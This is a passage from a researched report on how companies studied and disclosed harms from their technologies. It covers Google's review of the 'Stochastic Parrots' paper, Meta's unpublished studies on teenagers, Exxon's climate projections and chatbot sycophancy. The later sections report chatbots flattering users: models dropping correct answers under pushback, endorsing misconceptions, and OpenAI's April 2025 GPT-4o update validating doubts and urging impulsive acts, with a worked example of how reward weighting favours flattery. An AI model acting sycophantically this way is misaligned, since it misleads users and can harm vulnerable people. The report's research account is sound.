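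MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had used a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination. The company said she had removed confidential documents. Her manager, Samy Bengio, later left for Apple. The conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a professor in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

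### Google's review of sensitive topics

Reuters found that since about June 2020 Google had told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis, the oil industry, China and bias in Google's own services (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, Insurance Journal, 2020). Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process.

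Reuters described three papers that changed during company review. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation software, the kind that chooses videos on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone" without hiding the real challenges. Their draft had warned of disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper said that such systems can promote accuracy, fairness and diversity, and it did not mention Google's products. Researchers also softened a passage about Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on translation.

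The remaining paper showed how to extract training data from GPT-2, including personal information and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors came from Google, OpenAI and several universities. A draft explained that such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but Google's review led the authors to remove this after more than 100 emails. Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, compared the lawyers' intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". The researchers had foreseen a legal problem for developers of AI models, who faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by 2025, according to Strauss and colleagues.

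Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the company was not suppressing the whole subject. In February 2021 its research managers promised to change the review process before July, and some teams began testing a questionnaire about project risks, according to a recording described in BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). But a Google source told Simonite that research on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

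### How the paper's warnings have fared

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) drew on earlier research, without running experiments of their own, to ask whether language models could be too big. Few of their warnings were new, and OpenAI's researchers had already raised several in GPT-3's impact statement.

Bender and colleagues first warned about energy use, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. But that procedure was a search through many possible designs, which developers do not repeat for every model. In the study that produced this estimate, the figure for training BERT once was about 1/435 as large. Google researchers, including Dean, calculated later in 2021 that the search had actually emitted about 1/88 of the estimate. Dean's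 objection to this part of the paper therefore had some merit, although a revision could have dealt with it. Bender and colleagues' general concern has held up better. They suggested that running models might eventually use far more energy than training them, and by 2026 electricity suppliers were struggling to meet the demand from data centers.

Bender and colleagues also advised developers to collect only as much text as they could document. Developers collected more than that, and the leading companies now reveal little about their training data. Copyright lawsuits have made that secrecy more important, though copyright was not among the paper's main concerns.

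The warning about bias has a mixed record. Bender and colleagues argued that text from the internet over-represents men, young people and people in rich countries. GPT-2, for instance, was trained on pages linked from Reddit, whose American users were 67% male in 2016. They feared that models would repeat abuse and preserve old attitudes, because retraining was too expensive to keep up with social change. They mentioned further training on selected text as a possible remedy but doubted it would be easy. Companies have since used human feedback to make openly abusive answers much rarer. Subtler bias is harder to remove, and universities now do most of the published research on it.

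"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) correctly warned that language models could leak personal data, citing a finding by Carlini's team that such data could be extracted more easily from larger models than from smaller ones. It was also right that people would trust fluent text for which no one was accountable, and lawyers have since got into trouble for relying on cases that a chatbot invented. The paper predicted services that would write students' term papers, which are now common. It also warned of "extreme harms" from systems that convincingly imitate people, and families have since sued the maker of companion chatbots.

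The paper's account of what language models can do has aged worst. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models pass tests of understanding, and asked whether work on ever larger models had led the field "down the garden path". Their practical doubt was mistaken, since by 2026 descendants of these models were writing working software and proving new theorems, though philosophers can still argue about whether a model understands anything. A lawmaker who relied on this part of the paper would have badly underestimated the technology and the harm that a capable system could do.

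Goldberg (2021) objected in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* that many of the dangers have little to do with model size. A small model trained on racist text will also produce racist text. The energy and privacy warnings do depend on size, but much of the rest concerns careless data collection.

### Publication in 2025 and 2026

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind BERT and OpenAI's GPT models, and published it in 2017. In 2025 a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). The laboratory delayed "strategic" papers about generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

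Google DeepMind withheld research mainly for commercial reasons, since investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the laboratory held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models and results that reflected badly on Google's own. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the laboratory did not block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected company time to fix the flaws before publication.

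OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both safety and competition as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, data or training method. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason matters more, because secrecy about how a model is made serves both. Safety cannot explain why a company would withhold the results of a test on which its model merely scored badly.

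Companies now publish much of what they find about a model's risks in system cards, documents released with the model. System cards grew out of model cards, which Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues introduced at Google in 2019 and OpenAI adopted for GPT-2. They typically report tests for dangerous abilities, bias and resistance to misuse, usually in far more detail than OpenAI gave for GPT-2. They are less informative about how the company built the model. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the sources of its training text, but the system cards of leading models now generally omit this information.

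Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count of research, so a fall in the number of company papers may overstate the loss of information about safety. But companies choose which tests to report in system cards, which are not peer reviewed as conference papers are. Outside academics who want better access usually have to let the company approve what they publish.

### Whether university openness helped

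Universities' freedom to publish did not consistently produce earlier warnings. Academics warned first about energy use, but OpenAI described the misuse of language models before its university partners measured it, and company and university researchers worked together to find that the models could leak training data.

Risky methods came mainly from companies rather than universities. Google published the transformer, OpenAI published the approach behind GPT-2, and Nvidia soon trained a larger model. The Brown graduates released a full-size model about two months before OpenAI did, but they copied a company's method, and there is no sign that their copy did much harm.

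Academic freedom mattered more after a warning had been written. Google could order its employees to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots", but it had no power over Bender, a tenured professor, who gave the draft to a reporter and defended it under her own name. She asked the reporter not to name the Google authors because she feared repercussions. The published paper lists four authors: two from the University of Washington, Gebru of the non-profit Black in AI, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". None gives Google as an affiliation, so a bibliometric study would not count it as a company paper, although Google employees helped write it.

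## Meta's unpublished research on teenagers

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, asked hundreds of thousands of people how the company's products affected them. Meta kept most of the results private until an employee leaked some of them in 2021 and lawsuits brought out more. This research was more specific than the paper Google tried to stop, which was about the general risks of a technology.

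Both products use recommendation algorithms, AI systems that choose what each person sees. The most detailed public account of what Meta knew about their effects is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. It quotes internal documents at length, but the lawyers chose the quotations to win their case.

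According to the brief, Meta's system predicts how a user will respond to each post, for example how likely the user is to share it or to watch more than 95% of it. It then adds up the predictions:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is a prediction and each *w* is the weight Meta gives it. Samuel's checkers formula had the same form, with features of the board in place of predictions about a person. The post with the highest score appears first. The system scores posts one at a time and ignores their sequence, so a girl who lingers on one dieting video could receive twenty more that each scored well. Separate programs enforce Meta's rules about harmful content. According to an internal document, changing from a chronological feed to a ranked one increased the time people spent in the app each day by 40%.

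### The documents leaked in 2021

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. The table lists some of the studies in the leak and in the later court filings. "Problematic use" means that people very often felt guilty about using Facebook or unable to control it, and that it very often harmed their sleep, relationships, parenting or work.

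| Year | Participants | Selected result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 American Facebook users | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% had mild |
| 2019 | 42,000 Facebook users in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
| 2019 | 22,410 Instagram users | Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls |
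| 2023 | 4,000 American teenagers | 28% had trouble controlling their use of Instagram |

Meta also surveyed 30,000 Instagram users in May 2019 and again that October. Teenagers reported significantly more bad experiences than adults did in 11 of the 18 problem areas it asked about. In another survey, of more than 50,000 people, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with that of others on Instagram.

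Many people misread the best-known result, "one in three", which covers only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Of those girls, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. If 40% of all girls felt bad about their bodies, for instance, the result would apply to about 13% of all girls. The most alarming number in the survey of 2,503 teenagers also covers only a subgroup. Of those who had wanted to kill themselves, 6% said the feeling started on Instagram. Meta calculated that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed, which would still be a large number of people on a service as big as Instagram.

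Pratiti Raychoudhury, then Meta's head of research, made three main objections to the *Journal*'s reporting. First, some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. Second, for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Third, the studies recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram, which can't establish how it affected them.

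The last objection is the strongest, because a girl who says her unhappiness began with Instagram might have become unhappy anyway. But the same doubt applies when teenagers say Instagram helps them, so this objection undermines the one before it. The objection about small samples is fair for the interviews and group discussions, but not for the surveys of 2,503 and 22,410 people.

Meta also released two leaked presentations with added notes that played down their conclusions. This angered the researchers who had done the work. One wrote privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus", and the researcher who wrote the survey of teenagers later testified that the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing".

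The brief is less convincing about the 2018 survey. Facebook published a paper from it that gave 3.1% as an upper limit on problematic use. That figure is defensible. The lawyers call it false because the company had also counted 55% of users as mild cases, but someone who occasionally feels guilty about scrolling doesn't meet Meta's own definition of problematic use. Meta's failure to publish a later estimate of 12.5% is harder to excuse. It got that figure, four times as high, after revising its questions to follow the format of standard mental health assessments.

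### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment that could test the effects of Facebook and Instagram without relying on users' opinions about those effects. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using both for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. The survey company Nielsen would help, and Meta would combine the survey answers with usage records. Researchers at Meta described the design internally as much better than that of outside studies.

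In pilot tests, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then ended the project, saying internally that bad publicity about the company had influenced the participants. Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the method was flawed and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to Firstpost, he also said the result matched earlier public studies of the same kind.

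Meta had identified a real weakness. Unlike patients given a dummy pill in a drug trial, people who leave Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But the same weakness existed when Meta designed the experiment. The researchers could have asked participants beforehand what they thought of Facebook and checked whether only its critics improved. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked colleagues whether publicity could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like a tobacco company.

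University economists had already published the main finding of Meta's pilot. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile. The public could therefore learn that a break could help without seeing Meta's pilot, but Meta's silence kept them from learning that the company had found the same thing.

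Senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. In December 2020, Facebook answered "No" for both. The pilot was not specifically about teenage girls, so it did not directly contradict these answers. But in 2018 Facebook had matched 20,000 people's survey responses with their usage records, so it knew how to look for such a correlation.

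Savage (2025), a former Meta researcher, told senators that the company's lawyers had prevented original research on harm to children who used its virtual reality headsets. Savage studied public app reviews instead. Meta disputed the allegations.

Meta sometimes acted on its research and talked about it. In *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed*, Abril (2019) reported that Facebook's researchers found people felt worse after endless scrolling. Their surveys helped persuade the company to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses. Facebook had already responded to this finding, which made it easier to discuss.

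### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

The *Journal*'s stories led a group of state attorneys general to investigate Meta, and 29 states sued it in federal court in 2023, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Families and school districts also filed thousands of cases. By early November 2026, juries had reached verdicts in two cases about harm to young people. A third verdict against Meta, in New Mexico, was about privacy.

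| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Amount | Appeal or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | In March a jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her | $3 million, plus $3 million in punitive damages | Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would |
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | A jury found against Meta in March, and a judge added to the award in August | $375 million, plus $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
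| States against Meta, Oakland | Meta settled in August, eight days after the trial began | Up to $17 billion over ten years | The settlement required court approval |
| Two teenagers against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles | Both companies settled by 2 November, during jury selection | Not announced | No verdict |
| New Mexico against Meta, on privacy | A jury found in September that Facebook had deceived users, and a judge set the penalty in October | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

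In the first case, TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta maintains that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. In New Mexico, jurors decided that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The $25 billion penalty, by contrast, followed the harvesting of data from about 87 million Facebook profiles for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica (Schuettler, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

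The Oakland settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories, and News From The States reported that it includes no admission of guilt. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, according to Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (2026), so some news stories give a total of $18 billion. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Meta owes $5 billion of the $17 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms.

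Meta also agreed to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has. Meta had considered at least one of these changes by 2019, when Instagram experimented with hiding likes.

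None of this settles the scientific question. The Los Angeles jury decided only what had harmed one woman, and a settlement does not establish cause. The Oakland trial ended before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify and before a jury could compare the company's private knowledge with its public statements. The judge had noted in an *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that neither side had yet identified the actual statements behind the states' claims of deception.

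### What university researchers knew

While Meta was running these studies, university researchers disagreed about whether social media did teenagers much harm. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.06 (√0.004), so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being at most about 0.06 standard deviations below average.

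Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that this average hid a much stronger link between heavy social media use and poor mental health among girls, because it combined boys with girls, and social media with television and other technology. Neither side could show from such surveys whether social media made girls unhappy or unhappy girls used more of it.

The surveys also measured use badly. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared people's own estimates of their media use with electronic records, and found a correlation of only 0.38. The estimates explained about 14% of the variation in actual use (0.38² = 0.144). Meta had the records for every user, but its best-known findings about teenagers also came from surveys, so the leak did not end the argument about cause. It mainly showed that people inside the company took seriously a danger that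 many outside researchers still doubted.

Universities did best when Meta cooperated. For the 2020 American election, Meta let academics design experiments with its staff and gave the academics control over the papers' content. In one experiment, published in 2025, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied more than 35,000 people. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of emotional well-being by 0.06 standard deviations more than leaving for one week did. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. This experiment answered much the same question as the one Meta had dropped. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed to observe it, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta had decided what data to offer.

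### Access that a company can withdraw

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, researchers at New York University, collected data without Facebook's permission. Thousands of volunteers for their project, Ad Observatory, installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which sent the researchers the advertisements the volunteers saw on Facebook. The project found political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label and showed how advertisers had chosen their audiences. In August 2021, a month before the *Journal*'s first stories, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. This also cut off their access to its advertising library and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts.

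Facebook said the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and might gather information about people who had not agreed to it. Facebook had reason to be careful, because a Cambridge University psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, had created the personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission had fined the company $5 billion over privacy. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect information about users' friends. Facebook also cited its privacy agreement with the commission, whose consumer protection director replied that the agreement did not forbid exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

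The European Union's Digital Services Act makes researchers' access to data less dependent on a company's goodwill. Under Article 40, researchers who study risks to society, including risks to minors and mental health, can request non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it can't choose which researchers get access. These rules took full effect in October 2025. That month, the European Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, which a separate provision covers.

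The law would have helped answer some of the questions in this dispute. For example, a professor could ask for records of how long teenagers use Instagram at night. But the professor has to know what to ask for, and can't order Meta to remove a feature for half its users to see what happens. The American settlement may give researchers another way to get data. According to IAPP, Meta will share data from consenting users with a new independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being.

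### Exxon's climate projections

Meta's researchers have no agreed measure of harm to check their findings against, whereas climate scientists can compare projections with the temperatures that followed. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected every available projection that the oil company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, Exxon's scientists projected about 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched the projections of independent academic and government scientists within the margin of error.

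In public, the company stressed doubt. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or sheer speculation. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. Its projections matched the academic ones, which supports the second claim but makes Raymond's dismissal of the models harder to justify.

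Exxon's scientists foresaw the harm about as well as university scientists did. Many of them published their work in journals, so specialists could read it while customers and voters heard the chief executive. Meta, by contrast, had data that universities lacked, and it kept more of its results from specialists as well as from the public. Its findings were less certain than Exxon's, so its silence was easier to defend. But a company can tell people about an uncertain result and explain the uncertainty, as Meta did with its notes once the *Journal* forced it to.

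### The research that stays hidden

The Exxon study is a fairer test than the brief against Meta because its authors scored every projection they could find, including those that turned out wrong. Lawyers have no reason to do that. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 studies find harm. If lawyers quote 15 of those and five of the others, 75% of the studies the public sees will have found harm, compared with 20% of all the studies.

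Other distortions work in the opposite direction. Settlements can end a case before damaging documents come out, and lawyers can stop a study before it begins, so that there are no results to find. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Insurance Journal noted that the school districts' brief makes much more detailed allegations against Meta than against TikTok, Snap and Google. Meta's products may have been worse, or Meta may have studied them more. If Meta did study them more, it supplied the most evidence against itself because it looked hardest for harm, which is the problem Taylor described in 1993.

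Besides making safer products, companies that fear this can publish their research, as Facebook did with its 2014 feed experiment, and face criticism for the research itself. They can also avoid research or do it more discreetly. Meta's 2023 study of 4,000 teenagers began only after senior managers had settled a legal dispute about it. In a message about the study's acronym, MYST, someone at the company objected that a cute name would make it sound "more interesting when/if it leaks".

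## Chatbots, flattery and emotional dependence

A university researcher warned in 1966 that people would trust chatbots too readily, nearly 60 years before families began suing chatbot companies. Companies later did much of the measuring, mostly of sycophancy and emotional dependence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for a chatbot and becoming distressed without it.

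### What Weizenbaum saw at MIT

Joseph Weizenbaum developed ELIZA, the first chatbot according to IEEE Spectrum, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program looked for keywords in the user's sentence and applied rules attached to them. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", one rule took the words between "you" and "me" and inserted them into a stock question, producing "What makes you think I hate you?" His best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask about something as familiar as boats without seeming ignorant.

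Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in this. If such a simple program could create an illusion of understanding, people might also believe that computers had judgement worth trusting.

Weizenbaum went further in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's conversations with the program, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. A popular version, quoted on a Seton Hill University page, merges the two stories and has the secretary objecting to the recordings. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people.

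University researchers disagreed about whether computer programs should provide therapy. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed that a similar program could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum thought that people should not hand such work to a machine. A 2025 trial by researchers at Dartmouth College gives Colby's hope some support. In the trial, 210 adults with mental health problems either used a specially built therapy chatbot or stayed on a waiting list, and symptoms of depression fell much more among those who used the chatbot.

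Weizenbaum's warning was specific and very early, but he relied on anecdotes and did not measure how many people would react as his secretary did, or whether it would hurt them.

### Google DeepMind's surveys of risk

In December 2021, before Google offered the public a chatbot built on a large language model, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. One was that people would treat a humanlike chatbot as a person, rely on it too much and tell it private things. Another was that a developer could exploit this trust to manipulate users. Six months later Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that one of the company's unreleased chatbots was sentient, so even his technical knowledge didn't protect him from the illusion.

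A list of 21 risks is weak evidence of foresight about any one of them, and Weidinger's team built on earlier university research. University researchers also documented emotional dependence on chatbots before the large laboratories did. In 2022 Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and her colleagues published an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to, and kept using it even when it made them unhappy. People who post about a product are not typical users, so the study shows that dependence existed but not how common it was.

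Google DeepMind's second survey, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (April 2024), had dozens of authors, some of them from universities. It covered relationships with chatbots in much more detail, including the dangers that a company would exploit users' emotional dependence or change a product without considering the people who relied on it. The second danger became real in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5. So many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

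### How Anthropic measured sycophancy

In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested a general worry about flattery by measuring how often a language model's answers matched its user's opinions. They had a model write short biographies of imaginary users with known opinions, then put each biography before a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's opinion more than 90% of the time on philosophy and AI research. Training with human feedback did not remove the problem.

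In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, again mostly at Anthropic, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more realistic conversations. In one test the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another, the user mentioned a wrong answer before the chatbot replied, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

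Sharma's team also looked for the cause in 15,000 human choices between answers, and found that agreeing with the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Developers who train a model with human feedback usually first train a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. The team gave Claude 2's preference model pairs of answers to users who held common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the mistake above a plain correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above a full and helpful correction 45% of the time.

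This is among the best examples of foresight by a company laboratory. The researchers identified a fault, measured it in their own employer's products and explained how ordinary training could make it worse. The 98% figure was less embarrassing because Claude 1.3 was no longer the newest version when the paper appeared, but the researchers also found sycophancy in Claude 2, which was on sale. The tests did not measure harm. A chatbot that abandons a correct answer about history is a nuisance, but nobody at Anthropic had yet studied how weeks of agreement affect someone who is paranoid or suicidal.

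### OpenAI's warning and its trial with MIT

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after releasing the text version of the model. The card reported that some early testers had spoken to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such talk looked harmless but needed longer study. It warned that users might come to need less contact with other people, which could comfort the lonely but damage healthy relationships. It also warned that a humanlike voice might add to the effect.

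The longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab (seven authors) and OpenAI (four). A review board approved the work. The team asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and collected more than 300,000 messages. They assigned each person at random to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice. The conversation was about a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything the participant liked.

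The table compares the kinds of chatbot. Apart from the minutes, each number is a regression coefficient, the estimated difference from the text group after adjusting for time spent, age, gender and the participant's starting score. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and the other two scales from 1 to 5, and negative coefficients indicate better outcomes than in the text group.

| Chatbot | Minutes a day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
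|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

These differences are small, and they are the opposite of what people worried about voices would expect. People also disclosed more about themselves in text. But adjusting for time spent weakens the comparison. Giving the chatbot a voice made people talk longer, so the adjustment removes some of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Among people who talked for a long time each day, the advantages of voice faded, and those with the neutral voice socialized less and showed more problematic use than those using text.

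Participants who discussed assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who talked about anything they liked.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign these people to use it more. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and grow lonelier for other reasons.

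Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across all the groups. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Meta's abandoned experiment on social media would have included a group that went without social media. Participants in the trial were about 40 years old on average and used ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day, with a maximum of under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about teenagers or people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

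Still, the trial filled part of a gap, since Strauss and colleagues had found no papers on chatbot addiction or relationships in the category where they looked. Each side supplied something the other lacked: OpenAI could alter ChatGPT's behaviour for the experiment, and MIT brought psychological methods and independent review. In a companion study, the two teams used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, and found that a small group of users accounted for much of that content.

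### The update of April 2025

A month after the trial appeared, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to write more of what scores well. The signals include correctness, safety and helpfulness. The new version added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

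A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. A user announces a reckless plan to quit a job. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins:

candid: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If the two signals have equal weight, the totals are 0.65 and 0.75, and training pushes the model toward flattery, even though neither signal has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery. In this example, training favors flattery once user approval has more than 37.5% of the weight.

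OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release.

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests covered mainly malicious users, along with answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert staff talked to the model to judge how it felt to use.
- A small number of real users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

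None of these measured sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B results than to the testers' concerns. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers. People like flattery, so a more sycophantic model would tend to score better.

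OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

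Anthropic's researchers had published the mechanism behind sycophancy 18 months earlier, and OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it. So OpenAI's failure was in measuring sycophancy and acting on it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem within a week, although many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had already noticed it. The withdrawal also didn't end sycophancy. In the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's models, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3.

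### How many users are in distress

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a typical week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

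These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already ill. OpenAI also warned that, because such conversations are so rare, small changes in its method would alter the estimates considerably. But only OpenAI had the usage data to produce these estimates.

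OpenAI published the estimates along with improvements to its model, which it had made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, 14 months after warning about it in the GPT-4o system card.

### The private lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent suit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had employed the founders and had recently licensed their technology. Google's researchers had published their second warning about emotional dependence six months before the suit.

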